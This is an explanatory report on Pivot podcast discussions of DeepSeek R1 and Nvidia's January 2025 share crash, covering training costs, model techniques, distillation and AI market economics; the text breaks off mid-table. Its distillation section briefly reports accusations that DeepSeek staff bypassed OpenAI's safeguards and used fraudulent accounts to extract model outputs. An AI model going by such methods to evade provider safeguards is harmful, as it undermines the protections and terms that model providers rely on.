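# Pivot on DeepSeek R1 and the January 2025 Nvidia sell-off

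## What had happened, and which episodes discuss it?

In January 2025 the Chinese artificial-intelligence company DeepSeek released R1, a language model that came close to the best American models and that anyone could download for free. On Monday 27 January investors sold shares in the companies that supply the AI industry. Nvidia, the American company that makes most of the chips on which large AI models run, lost more than half a trillion dollars of market value that day. *Pivot* is an American podcast about business, technology and politics. Its hosts, Kara Swisher and Scott Galloway, discussed DeepSeek on their own in an episode released on 28 January and with the investor Reid Hoffman in one released on 31 January.

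### DeepSeek and its models

Liang Wenfeng founded DeepSeek in Hangzhou in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, his hedge fund, which uses computer models in its trading. On 26 December 2024 the company released DeepSeek-V3, a general model that answers questions and writes text and code, much like the models behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. On 20 January 2025 it released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model made by further training V3 to write out intermediate steps before it answers.

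The further training worked mostly by trial and error. V3 made many attempts at problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming exercises. A program rewarded the correct attempts, and the training made the model more likely to produce similar ones. Over many rounds, the model came to write long drafts in which it tried an approach, checked it and sometimes started again. OpenAI had offered its own reasoning model, o1, since September 2024, and in DeepSeek's tests R1 performed about as well. On the 2024 AIME, a competition exam for strong American high-school students, R1 scored 79.8% and o1 79.2%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, R1 was about four points behind. R1 also showed its full working, while o1 showed users only a summary, and this probably helped win over people who had never seen a reasoning model at work.

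Both V3 and R1 are open-weight models, meaning that DeepSeek put their weights online for anyone to download, run and modify. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model acquires in training, and V3 has 671 billion of them. The hosts of *Pivot* usually say "open source", as most people did that week. The term slightly overstates how open the models are, since DeepSeek withheld its training data and much of its training code.

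A few other terms come up constantly in the two episodes. Training means building a model from data, which a company does once per model at great expense. Inference means running the finished model to answer users, and its cost grows with every question. Both need GPUs, chips that do many simple calculations at once, and Nvidia makes most of the GPUs in AI data centers. Since October 2022, US export controls have banned the sale of the most advanced GPUs to China or required a license for it. DeepSeek reported that it had trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia made for China to comply with the first version of those rules, and that the training run cost under $6 million.

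People tended to use the name DeepSeek for the company, its two models and its app. Swisher introduced DeepSeek to listeners as a new AI model. Galloway (2025), in *A New AI World*, a post on his own site dated 7 February, described it as a chatbot that High-Flyer had released in December, and gave the training cost as the chatbot's. But the December release was the V3 model, and the cost was for training V3. R1 and the app that let people use it for free caused most of the alarm in late January.

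### From the release to the sell-off

DeepSeek published nothing new on the weekend before the crash. V3 had been public for a month and R1 for a week, and American markets had traded normally for four days after R1 came out. The news of those days pointed the other way, if anything. On 21 January President Trump stood beside the heads of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to announce Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on AI data centers, and on the 24th Meta said that it would raise its capital spending for the year to between $60 billion and $65 billion. (Capital spending, or "CapEx" on the podcast, is what companies spend on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips.)

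Many more people learned of R1 through DeepSeek's free phone app, which had come out earlier in January and let users switch on the model. Fortune (2025), citing the market tracker App Figures, reported that the app had 1.6 million downloads by 25 January and held first place in the iPhone app stores of Australia, Canada, China, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. By Monday morning it ranked above ChatGPT on Apple's American chart of free apps, and investors who did not read technical papers had heard of it.

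Fortune also explained why this hurt Nvidia in particular. For two years investors had bet that better AI would require ever more advanced chips. DeepSeek had released a model of comparable quality, apparently using fewer and weaker ones. If others could do the same, the industry might need fewer Nvidia chips and less networking equipment, rented computing power and electricity. Investors sold shares in all of these businesses that day. Much of the hosts' later argument was about whether models like DeepSeek's would reduce demand in this way.

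Swisher and Galloway recorded the first episode while the market was still open, so the share prices Swisher read out differ from the closing prices. Some were higher and others were lower.

| | What it supplies | Fall quoted by Swisher | Fall at the close, 27 January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | GPUs | 16% | 17.0% |
| Broadcom | custom AI chips, networking | – | 17.4% |
| Oracle | rented computing power | 10% | 13.8% |
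| Microsoft | rented computing power, software | nearly 4% | 2.1% |
| Constellation Energy | electricity | – | about 21% |
| Vistra | electricity | – | about 28% |
| Nasdaq Composite | (share index, heavy in technology) | – | 3.1% |

Nvidia's 17% fall erased $589 billion in market value by Fortune's count, the largest one-day loss for any company up to then. Headlines rounded the figure up, as in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap* (McKenna, 2025). The previous record, about $279 billion in September 2024, was also Nvidia's. The company began the day as the most valuable in the world and ended it third, behind Apple and Microsoft.

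The surprising entries in the table are Vistra and Constellation, which own power stations. Their shares had soared in 2024 because investors expected data centers to need enormous amounts of electricity, so they had more room to fall than the chipmakers' shares.

The sell-off did not extend to the whole market. The Dow Jones Industrial Average, which gave much less weight to chipmakers, rose that day. Apple, which had spent comparatively little on AI, also rose, as did Meta, which was spending heavily but gave its models away and stood to gain from cheaper methods. One of the hosts said in the first episode that the correction had only taken the shares back three months. Nvidia's shares went back closer to four months, as their closing price of $118.42 was about the same as at the start of October.

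Galloway told listeners that half a trillion dollars was the value of the entire global car industry without Tesla, and he repeated the claim in his February post. That figure is far too low. Toyota alone was worth roughly $250 billion at the time, and together with BYD, Ferrari, General Motors and the three big German groups it was worth more than Nvidia lost.

Nvidia's shares rose almost 9% on Tuesday, the day the first episode came out, and slipped again on Wednesday. By Thursday, when the hosts spoke with Hoffman, the company had regained about a quarter of what it had lost.

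### The podcast, its hosts and its guest

*Pivot* began in 2018 and comes out twice a week under the New York Magazine name. Vox Media, which owned the magazine in January 2025, distributes it. *Kara Swisher took Silicon Valley by force* (Sloan, 2026), an Associated Press profile, describes the show as effectively a joint venture between Swisher, Galloway and Vox Media, with a staff of five and, by Galloway's estimate, $15 million to $20 million of business in 2026. Lupa Systems, James Murdoch's holding company, completed its purchase of the magazine and the podcast network in July 2026 and kept the Vox Media name. Swisher and Galloway still host the show. They started a weekly newsletter in November, as Fischer (2026) reports in *Kara Swisher and Scott Galloway to launch Pivot Post newsletter*.

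Swisher is a journalist who has covered the technology industry for more than thirty years and knows many of its leaders personally. Galloway is a marketing professor at New York University's business school who has also started and sold companies. He thinks about technology mainly as an investor does, asking who will make money from it and for how long. Neither is an engineer, and in the second episode Swisher admitted that they did not know enough about DeepSeek and had brought Hoffman in to explain it.

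Hoffman co-founded the professional network LinkedIn, which Microsoft bought in 2016. He knew the subject he was explaining to the audience, but he also had financial interests and responsibilities connected to it. In January 2025 he sat on Microsoft's board and was a partner at Greylock, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups. He was also an early investor in OpenAI, DeepSeek's best-known competitor, and had left OpenAI's board in 2023 because of possible conflicts with his other investments. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer and one of Nvidia's largest customers, and DeepSeek had just put its heavy spending on data centers in doubt. Hoffman also had a book to promote, *Superagency*, an optimistic account of what AI will do for people.

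Some of these ties have since changed. *Microsoft taps Stripe co-founder John Collison for its board* (Bishop, 2026) reports that Hoffman is leaving Microsoft's board in December 2026. *Reid Hoffman says SpaceX is 'not an AI company'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes him as an investor in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic.

### The two episodes

The first episode, "DeepSeek Shockwaves, Nvidia's Plunge, and Target's DEI Rollback", runs for 58 minutes. Swisher and Galloway recorded it on 27 January, the day of the crash: one of them mentions that "today" is the 80th anniversary of the liberation of Auschwitz. The sell-off was still under way, so they didn't know the closing prices and had very little expert analysis to draw on.

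DeepSeek is the lead story but takes up less than half of the hour. Deciphr AI's *DeepSeek Shockwaves, Nvidia's Plunge, and Target's DEI Rollback*, a set of machine-made notes on the whole show, has 21 headings. Five concern DeepSeek and the markets, and a sixth concerns Meta's spending on data centers. The hosts also discuss the care of elderly parents, a brief trade standoff with Colombia, a possible sale of TikTok to Oracle and other investors, and Target's retreat from its diversity goals. Another topic is a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character.AI over the suicide of a 14-year-old boy who had been talking to one of its bots. The company was claiming First Amendment protection, and the hosts wanted platforms to be liable for harm to children.

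The second episode dates from Thursday 30 January, came out the next day, and again starts with DeepSeek. The publisher's description, in New York Magazine's *DeepSeek Fallout, Meta Settles with Trump, and Guest Host Reid Hoffman*, lists DeepSeek "hype and fears" and a case for why spending money on AI is good. The episode then turns to politics: Meta's $25 million settlement with Trump, the White House's offer of buyouts to federal employees, Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s confirmation hearings, and whether Swisher might get one of the new seats for podcasters at White House briefings.

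Three days later, there was more to discuss. Engineers had had time to read DeepSeek's papers, and Microsoft and Meta had reported earnings on the Wednesday and defended their spending plans. OpenAI had also said it saw signs that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of OpenAI's models. Training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model is called distillation.

The second episode has a complete machine transcript, but it doesn't name the speakers. The first is covered by notes from Deciphr AI, whose quotations are also unattributed, and by Daily Intelligencer's *DeepSeek May Be the Walmart of AI*, which includes an edited version of the opening exchange with the speakers named. The notes are not always reliable. In one quotation, Nancy Pelosi, the Speaker Emerita, appears as "Speaker Amitopelosi". Another seems to give a host's own opinion that DeepSeek has profited from open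 research and open source, but the words are nearly identical to a post by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, which one of the hosts was presumably reading aloud.

The context often shows who is speaking. Hoffman's remarks about his own investments identify him, and Galloway can be identified by several comparisons he reused in the February post, including those to the car industry, airlines and personal computer makers. Where neither clue helps, this report attributes the line to "one of the speakers".

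## Was DeepSeek as cheap and as independent as it seemed?

In the first episode, Swisher introduced DeepSeek as a model that operates "at a fraction of the cost" of its American rivals and uses fewer high-end chips. In the second, she and Hoffman discussed a figure of $5 million to $6 million. Galloway's February post compared $5 million for DeepSeek with $100 million for OpenAI. Swisher's phrase refers to the cost of running a model, while the dollar figures are for training one. Neither includes what DeepSeek had already spent to be able to train such models.

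Swisher was right about running costs, at least as far as customers could tell. DeepSeek charged software developers $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output (a token is a word or a piece of one), while OpenAI charged $60 for the same amount from o1. Some of that gap may have been a subsidy. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) suspected in *DeepSeek Debates*, an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, that DeepSeek was selling at cost to win customers. They also pointed out that Google had released a reasoning model a month before R1 and charged even less for it, but that model got very little attention.

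### The $5.6 million

The training figure comes from the company's own *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). DeepSeek counted GPU hours (one chip running for one hour) and multiplied them by $2, its assumed hourly rent for an H800. Nearly all the hours went on pre-training, in which the model learned to predict the next token across 14.8 trillion tokens of text. Pre-training took about 54 days on 2,048 chips.

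DeepSeek did not disclose a cost for R1 until September 2025, when *Nature* published a revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). That cost estimate assumes the same rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Stage | GPU hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pre-training | 2,664,000 | $5,328,000 |
| V3: extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: final tuning | 5,000 | $10,000 |
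| **V3 in all** | **2,788,000** | **$5,576,000** |
| R1-Zero, an experimental forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Making training examples for R1 | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| **R1 stage in all** | **147,000** | **$294,000** |

The $294,000 covers only turning V3's base model into R1. Someone starting from nothing would also have to pay for the base model, bringing the total to about $5.9 million. CTV News compared the $294,000 with the much higher figures for American models.

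Many people thought even the larger number was impossibly low. Stratechery, a newsletter about the technology business, checked it on the day of the crash by estimating how much arithmetic V3's training required and how fast 2,048 H800s could do it. By those estimates, the chips would have needed about two weeks at full speed. Training never runs at full speed, and DeepSeek reported that it took nearly eight weeks, so the claim is plausible.

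DeepSeek never presented the $5.576 million as the cost of developing V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states, in the same paragraph as the figure, that it excludes earlier research and test runs on architectures, algorithms and data. The figure also omits salaries. The rent used to calculate it is notional, because DeepSeek mostly ran its own data centers and had to buy the chips. V3's final tuning also used material from an early R1-series model, and the 5,000 hours counted for that tuning do not include the cost of the R1-series model.

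Estimates of the total cost are far higher. Patel and colleagues were confident that DeepSeek and its parent High-Flyer had spent well over $500 million on GPUs. They put total spending on servers at about $1.6 billion and operating costs at another $944 million. They believed the two companies had access to around 50,000 Nvidia Hopper GPUs, a generation that includes the H800, and shared them between trading, research, training and serving users. These are one firm's estimates, and it didn't publish all its evidence, but even the lowest is about 90 times the famous figure.

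Comparing the $5.6 million with Galloway's $100 million overstates DeepSeek's advantage, because training became much cheaper for everyone between GPT-4 and V3. The $100 million probably goes back to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was asked whether GPT-4 had cost that much to train and said it had cost more, as *Dispelling DeepSeek Myths, Studying V3* (Lyons, 2025) recounts. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022, more than two years before V3 came out. Patel and colleagues cite estimates that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, $100 million would fall to about $6 million in two years. V3 was better than the original GPT-4, so DeepSeek was somewhat ahead of the trend, but by far less than a factor of 20.

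DeepSeek still does well against models from 2024, which make a fairer comparison. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also said that week that Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost tens of millions of dollars to train. Meta's largest open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, came out five months before V3 and took 11 times as many GPU hours to train, as Willison noted in *DeepSeek_V3.pdf*.

### How V3 saved computation

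V3 took fewer GPU hours to train than Llama mostly because it uses only a small part of the model for each token. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters on every token. DeepSeek divided much of V3 into small sub-networks called experts, and a router sends each token only to the experts it scores highest for that token. As a result, V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time. Llama uses about 11 times as many, and Meta trained it on a similar amount of text, so this design choice could account for nearly the whole gap in GPU hours.

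A well-known weakness of the method is that if the router sends most of the work to a few experts, the chips holding the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven use, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead made small adjustments to each expert's score in the router, lowering it when the expert had too much work and raising it when it had too little.

A second technique saves memory, mainly when the finished model answers users. To write each new token, a language model uses numbers it has stored for every earlier token, and in a long conversation these fill a chip's memory. V3 stores a compressed version of these numbers and expands it as needed. Patel and colleagues put the reduction at about 93% compared with the standard method. DeepSeek published this technique in May 2024 with its previous model.

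DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, where most developers used 16 bits. Shorter numbers take less memory, and the chip multiplies them faster. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* explains that the gain is less than double because some numbers have to stay in a longer format. American laboratories were already doing this, according to Patel and colleagues, though DeepSeek was the first to publish results for a model of this size.

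The rest was engineering around a limitation of the H800, the chip DeepSeek could legally buy. It calculates as fast as Nvidia's unrestricted version but exchanges data with other chips more slowly. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage that traffic, and had to write code at a lower level than Nvidia's usual software allows. Stratechery took this as a sign that the company really had trained on H800s, reasoning that nobody with better chips would have bothered.

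### How DeepSeek trained R1

The reinforcement learning behind R1, a form of trial and error, was simple enough for other laboratories to copy within weeks. Guo and colleagues first made R1-Zero from V3's base model, which had only learned to predict text. They gave the model questions in mathematics, programming, science and logic, and it produced 16 answers to each. An answer could earn one reward for being correct and another for setting out its working in the required format.

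DeepSeek then compared each answer with the other 15 by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct and all have the right format. Each correct answer scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the training adjusts the model to make the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are right, or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. The older method needs a second model, about as large as the first, to predict how well each answer will turn out. Comparing answers within a group makes that second model unnecessary.

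R1-Zero's score on the AIME exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 rounds of training, although nobody had shown it how to reason. It almost never used the word "wait" at first, but after about round 8,000 it often did when going back over its steps.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, though, and switched between English and Chinese. For R1, DeepSeek selected correct and readable answers from R1-Zero, and human annotators and V3 rewrote them in a more natural style. The company trained the base model on a few thousand of these and then repeated the reinforcement learning. It used the resulting model to generate about 600,000 worked solutions, added 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other ordinary tasks, and trained on all of them. A last round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpful and harmless answers. By this account, R1's examples of reasoning came from DeepSeek's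 own models and staff.

### LeCun and Hoffman on who helped DeepSeek

People were surprised by the low cost, and also that a little-known Chinese company had apparently done this by itself. Two experts disputed the claim of independence in different ways, one speaking on the podcast and the other paraphrased there.

Swisher paraphrased Yann LeCun of Meta in the first episode. Kellogg (2025) quotes LeCun's post in full in *Bluesky Thread*. In it, LeCun told people who thought China was surpassing the United States in AI that open-source models were instead surpassing proprietary ones. He said DeepSeek had benefited from open work such as Meta's PyTorch (a software library for building models) and Llama, added new ideas of its own, and published the results so that everyone else could benefit. The quotation in Deciphr AI's notes omits the new ideas, which makes DeepSeek sound more derivative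 than it does in LeCun's post.

LeCun was right that DeepSeek built on published research, as every AI company does. But DeepSeek trained V3 from scratch rather than modifying Llama, and used Llama only for two of the six small models it released alongside R1. His word "surpassing" was also generous, since R1 had roughly matched o1 and OpenAI had already demonstrated a stronger model, o3. LeCun's conclusion suited his employer, which was the main American company giving its models away.

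Hoffman suspected that DeepSeek had more direct help. It is common knowledge among developers that large models help to train small ones. He thought DeepSeek had probably had such help or else had a large cluster of chips, though he called this speculation. In either case, he concluded, its success did not show that AI could do without large-scale computing.

The best evidence for Hoffman's starting point is in the first version of DeepSeek's R1 paper, from January 2025, which compares two ways of improving a 32-billion-parameter model. Reinforcement learning alone brought the model to 47% on the AIME, while training it on R1's answers brought it to 72.6% with far less computing. R1 itself fits the description less well, because it isn't really a small model that needed a big one to teach it. It has more parameters than Llama 3.1 405B and is cheap because it uses few of them at once.

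The speculation about a cluster was partly right. If Patel and colleagues' estimate is anywhere near correct, DeepSeek had many more chips for experiments than the 2,048 it used to train V3. But there is no good reason to think it secretly used more for that run, because 2,048 are enough to account for it.

Hoffman's conclusion that scale still mattered doesn't really depend on the speculation. R1 needed a strong base model, which took 2.7 million GPU hours to pre-train, and the same reinforcement learning did much less for a smaller model. This evidence doesn't settle how much scale is worth paying for, which Hoffman also argued about in defending the big companies' spending.

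### Did DeepSeek copy OpenAI?

The help Hoffman had in mind is distillation, in which one model learns from the outputs of another. Companies often distill their own models to make versions that are cheaper to run. Distilling a competitor's model is also technically easy, since anyone with a paid account can collect its answers, but OpenAI's terms of service forbid using its models' answers to build a rival.

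Suspicion began with V3, which sometimes identified itself as ChatGPT, as thezvi noted in *DeepSeek v3*. That is weak evidence, because the web is full of text that ChatGPT wrote. In late January, OpenAI told the *Financial Times* that DeepSeek had used its model to train a competitor. OpenAI was more careful in its public statement, saying it was "reviewing" indications of this (Semafor, *OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of training competitor on its model*, 2025). David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, treated the matter as nearly proven, according to *DeepSeek used OpenAI’s model to train its competitor using ‘distillation’* (Nolan, 2025). Bloomberg reported that Microsoft's security researchers had seen people they believed to be linked to DeepSeek extracting large amounts of data through OpenAI's developer service in the autumn of 2024. The timing fits the accusation, because neither V3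 nor R1 had come out yet.

The most specific accusation about R1 appears in *DeepSeek Unmasked*, a report published in April 2025 by the House of Representatives' select committee on China. OpenAI told the committee that DeepSeek employees had bypassed safeguards to extract reasoning from OpenAI's models, and had used the models to grade answers and filter training data. The committee judged it highly likely that DeepSeek had used distillation unlawfully. Neither the committee nor OpenAI published the account records or samples that would let outsiders check these claims.

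DeepSeek replied in the *Nature* version of the R1 paper, where Guo and colleagues state that V3's base model learned only from ordinary web pages and e-books. They concede that some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up some of their abilities indirectly. They deny intentionally adding such material, but the denial in the paper covers only the last phase of pre-training. In exchanges with the journal's referees, they went further and said that R1 had not learned by copying examples of reasoning from OpenAI's models.

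The referees could check the method but not the data, which DeepSeek had not released. Lewis Tunstall of the AI company Hugging Face, one of the referees, said he could not be completely sure that R1 had used no OpenAI examples. But he said in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* that DeepSeek probably hadn't needed them, since other laboratories had since got strong results with similar reinforcement learning. This is a good argument against the idea that R1's reasoning must have come from o1. DeepSeek may still have used OpenAI examples to save work, and according to Stratechery it would be odd if it hadn't, given how common the practice was. If it did, the count of GPU hours would still be correct, but OpenAI would have paid for part of the work.

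The accusations of 2026 are mainly about later models. In February OpenAI told the same House committee that people connected with DeepSeek were still trying to access OpenAI's models, now through intermediaries that disguised where the requests came from. Later that month Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. It attributed just over 150,000 of these to DeepSeek, including requests to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, but did not connect them with R1.

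## Would cheap AI take the profits away from Nvidia and the large AI companies?

If a company can train a good model for a few million dollars and then give it away, it's not obvious who will pay for the expensive ones. Investors worried about this on 27 January, and Galloway came to share the worry, but he first told listeners to temper their reaction. Nvidia's loss of half a trillion dollars in market value sounded enormous beside his (mistaken) figure for the world's car makers, but its share price had only fallen to where it was a few months earlier. According to a quotation in Deciphr AI's notes, the stocks that had crashed were "only up 70% for the year now, not 98". Nvidia had done better than that, with its shares still about 94% above their price a year earlier.

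One of the speakers still wondered whether a "massive correction" would spread to the whole Nasdaq, but it didn't that day. Financial economists separate the effect of a company's own news from the market's by estimating how far its shares would normally have moved with the market. Nvidia's shares tended to move about twice as far as the S&P 500, which fell 1.5%, so they would ordinarily have fallen about 3%. The other 14 percentage points of their fall were specific to Nvidia and its industry. Siegler points out in *Post-Explosion, Seeking the DeepSeek Fallout* that the other big technology companies suffered far less. Investors seem to have expected money to move from companies that sell computing power to companies that use it, which is close to what Galloway went on to argue.

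### Walmart or Tiffany

Galloway expected the AI market to split into a cheap tier, which would include DeepSeek, and a luxury tier. He compared the two to Walmart and Tiffany.

Comparing cheap AI to Walmart and expensive AI to Tiffany overstates how much profit cheap AI can make. Walmart was worth more than $700 billion that month, far more than the roughly $16 billion the luxury group LVMH paid for Tiffany in 2021. Walmart makes money because few rivals can match its warehouses and buying power. But anyone with enough GPUs can run R1 without paying DeepSeek, so the companies that offer it have to compete on price, which leaves little profit for any of them.

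The market has split between cheap and expensive models, though largely inside companies. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each sell both kinds, and customers often use both. Businesses have also been more willing to pay for the better models than investors feared during the sell-off. Menlo Ventures, in *The State of Generative AI in the Enterprise* (2025), estimated that open-weight models' share of companies' use fell from 19% to 11% in the year after R1 came out. Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic and relied heavily on a survey of American companies, so the exact numbers deserve some caution.

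### Airlines, Gateway and vaccines

Galloway argued more broadly that AI could be enormously valuable and still be a bad business. He made the full argument in *A New AI World* and credited the idea to Robert Armstrong, a *Financial Times* columnist. On 30 January, Armstrong had said on another of Galloway's podcasts that AI might become much more competitive, with consumers getting much of the value.

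Galloway describes how earlier technologies made fortunes. The government finances the basic technology, and talented people build products on it. A few chief executives then raise cheap capital, overwhelm their competitors and win over the regulators. He thinks search, social media and online shopping all produced trillion-dollar companies this way. He says perhaps no company will do the same with AI.

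His main example is air travel. Sixty years earlier, his mother had crossed the Atlantic by steamship, which took seven days and cost four times what flying does now. He had just flown from London to New York in seven hours, and the cheapest tickets on that route cost $400. Passengers got nearly all of that gain. Airlines made thin profits for years and then lost them in bad periods. By his figure, they lost $128 billion in 2020.

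Galloway doesn't explain why airlines do so badly, but the usual explanation fits AI quite well. An airline spends heavily on planes but very little on each extra passenger, and a seat empty at take-off earns nothing, so airlines competing on a route keep cutting fares. A data center's owner has also paid for the equipment in advance and can't save idle hours to sell later. If customers think several models are equally good, each seller has a reason to undercut the others.

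The second example is Gateway, whose board Galloway sat on in 2006. He says it was then the second-largest maker of personal computers by units sold. He had raised and invested $90 million for 18% of the company. Eighteen months later Gateway sold itself to the Taiwanese company Acer, because its chief executive feared that it might run out of money. Galloway remembers a price of $900 million, but Acer announced $710 million. His other examples are the vaccine maker Moderna, whose shares fell from nearly $500 in the pandemic to $33, and email, where he guesses that users may get 99% of the value.

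I would expect these examples to persuade anyone who has owned airline shares.

These examples are weaker evidence than they seem, though, because each concerns a low-profit part of its industry. While Gateway struggled, Microsoft and Intel sold nearly every computer maker something it couldn't easily get elsewhere, and both kept large profits for decades. Nvidia's position in AI is much more like Intel's than Gateway's. A company selling a model that customers can swap for another is closer to Gateway.

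Galloway also lists three signs that a technology's benefits will spread widely: governments or universities developed it, it is open source, or it is too basic for anyone to monopolize. GPS is one of his examples, but he also names it among the technologies that produced trillion-dollar companies. Who profits evidently depends less on a technology's public origins than on whether a company controls something that other companies need and can't copy.

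He doesn't regard any of this as bad news. Billions of people would benefit from AI, and he thinks Americans have become too used to measuring success by share prices.

### Hoffman's case for spending

Hoffman agreed that competition would increase but still expected large winners, perhaps fifteen big technology companies instead of seven. One of his reasons was network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it. Another was integration, because replacing an AI system is expensive once a business has connected it to its records and daily work.

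Network effects look like the weaker reason, because a chatbot, unlike Hoffman's LinkedIn, works about as well for one user as for a million. Integration hasn't been very effective at keeping customers either. Menlo estimated that OpenAI's share of companies' spending on models fell from 50% in 2023 to 27% in 2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 40%. But most of that money moved between large American companies, so Hoffman may be right about the number of winners even if none of them is secure.

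He also defended the data centers. If training became cheaper, their owners could use the same GPUs to answer users, and he thought the investment might pay for itself in five to seven years. Nvidia had estimated in early 2024 that this use, called inference, already accounted for about 40% of its data center sales. The payback period is more doubtful. Buildings and power connections last that long, but Meta writes off its servers over five and a half years, and in 2025 Amazon shortened the period for some of its own from six years to five. If the chips wear out or become obsolete that quickly, they would need replacing before a seven-year payback was complete.

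Hoffman's boldest claim was that an assistant only 20% better could justify ten times as many GPUs, because billions of people would share the cost. As an invented example, suppose the GPUs for training an assistant cost $1 billion a year, ten times as many cost $10 billion, and the ordinary assistant is worth $100 a year to each user. The better one is then worth $20 more to each user, which would justify the extra $9 billion if more than 450 million people used it.

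| Illustrative case | Extra cost per user per year | Extra value per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion users, more GPUs for training only | $4.50 | $20 |
| 10 million users, more GPUs for training only | $900 | $20 |
| 2 billion users, and serving each also rises from $5 to $50 | $49.50 | $20 |

With these numbers, the extra training pays off above 450 million users. This assumes the additional GPUs are a fixed cost shared across all users. If the better assistant also needs ten times the computing for every answer, the cost grows with each new user, and having more users doesn't help. This matters for reasoning models, which improve their answers partly by using more computing on each one.

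Even in the first case, the user gains the $20. The company earns it only if it can charge for the improvement, and a rival with an equally good assistant would push the price down. Hoffman can therefore be right about what is worth building even if Galloway is right about who benefits.

### Would companies that buy AI spend less?

Galloway predicted that companies buying AI would spend 30, 50 or even 80% less than they had planned. Hoffman only partly agreed. The prediction is easy to defend if it is about the price of a given task. Stanford's *AI Index Report* (2025) found that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, on a standard test fell from $20 per million tokens in November 2022 to 7 cents in October 2024. Reasoning models also became less expensive. In June 2025, OpenAI cut the price of o3's output to $8 per million tokens, 87% below what it had charged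 for o1 in January.

Menlo estimated that companies' total spending on generative AI rose from $11.5 billion in 2024 to $37 billion in 2025. Most companies found more work for the models. But some may well have spent less than they planned, since a business that gave a model the same work every month could have saved 80% by switching to a cheaper one.

Economists call this pattern the Jevons paradox, after William Stanley Jevons, who observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal as steam engines became more efficient. Cheaper power made engines worth using in places where they had been too expensive. Suppose a company buys 100 units of AI at $1 each, and the price then falls to 10 cents. Its bill drops from $100 to $30 if it now buys 300 units, but doubles to $200 if it buys 2,000. Spending rises only if use grows by a larger factor than the price falls, which here means more than tenfold,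 and that growth is not guaranteed.

Several people made this argument within a day of the crash. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that the new model could increase demand for AI across the industry (Fortune, 2025). Pat Gelsinger, who had recently left as Intel's chief executive, gave a similar argument as one of his reasons for optimism (Colvin, 2025, *Ex–Intel CEO Pat Gelsinger sees 3 reasons for optimism*). On the day of the crash, Kahn (2025), in *DeepSeek caused a $600 billion freakout*, also doubted that DeepSeek was as dangerous to Nvidia as many assumed. Nadella had an interest in defending Microsoft's spending, but he turned out to be right about demand.

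The writer Jon Stokes, quoted in thezvi's *DeepSeek*, also objected to the sell-off on more technical grounds. He called R1 "a new type of scaling" that also needs many GPUs, and found Nvidia's fall incoherent. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, made much the same case in a February 2025 interview. He said investors had pictured AI as a large training run followed by instant answers that took little computing, and had overlooked the computing needed for further training and reasoning. On Nvidia's earnings call a few days later, he said reasoning models could use 100 times as much computing per answer as older ones.

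Huang's explanation makes it harder to attribute all of the later growth to the Jevons paradox. Some of the growth came because AI got cheaper, but some came because models could do new things, such as writing software for hours at a time, and used far more tokens to do them. Total spending doesn't show how much each contributed.

The biggest buyers of chips didn't cut back. In the first episode, one of the hosts expected Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together to spend over $300 billion on capital expenditures in 2025. They spent about $410 billion, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026). To recover the 2025 spending alone within Hoffman's five to seven years, they would need to earn roughly $60 billion to $80 billion a year after running costs.

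### Nvidia's profits and its share price

Nvidia's profits grew after the crash about as fast as its sales. In the quarter that ended on 26 January 2025, the day before the crash, it had revenue of $39.3 billion and net income of $22.1 billion. In the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, both were almost three times as large, at $115.8 billion and $65.3 billion. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of its products, rose from 73% to 74.8%. If cheap models had forced Nvidia to compete on price, its gross margin should have fallen.

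Nvidia's customers have also become more varied. Sales to the largest cloud and internet companies came to $60.1 billion in the October quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Sales to smaller AI cloud companies, industry and other businesses were $47.5 billion, nearly triple the year before. Nvidia forecast $130 billion in revenue for the next quarter, assuming no data center computing revenue from China, though it expected its gross margin to slip to 71 or 72%. It had raised its commitments to suppliers from $279 billion to $390 billion, which would hurt the company if demand fell.

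Nvidia's share price has been less steady. It fell below its low from the DeepSeek sell-off in April 2025, when President Trump's tariffs hit the whole market, and passed its pre-DeepSeek level in June. Nvidia became the first company worth $4 trillion in July and the first worth $5 trillion in October. The next year, its value rose to almost $6 trillion and then fell most of the way back.

| Date | Nvidia's market value | Circumstances |
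|---|---|---|
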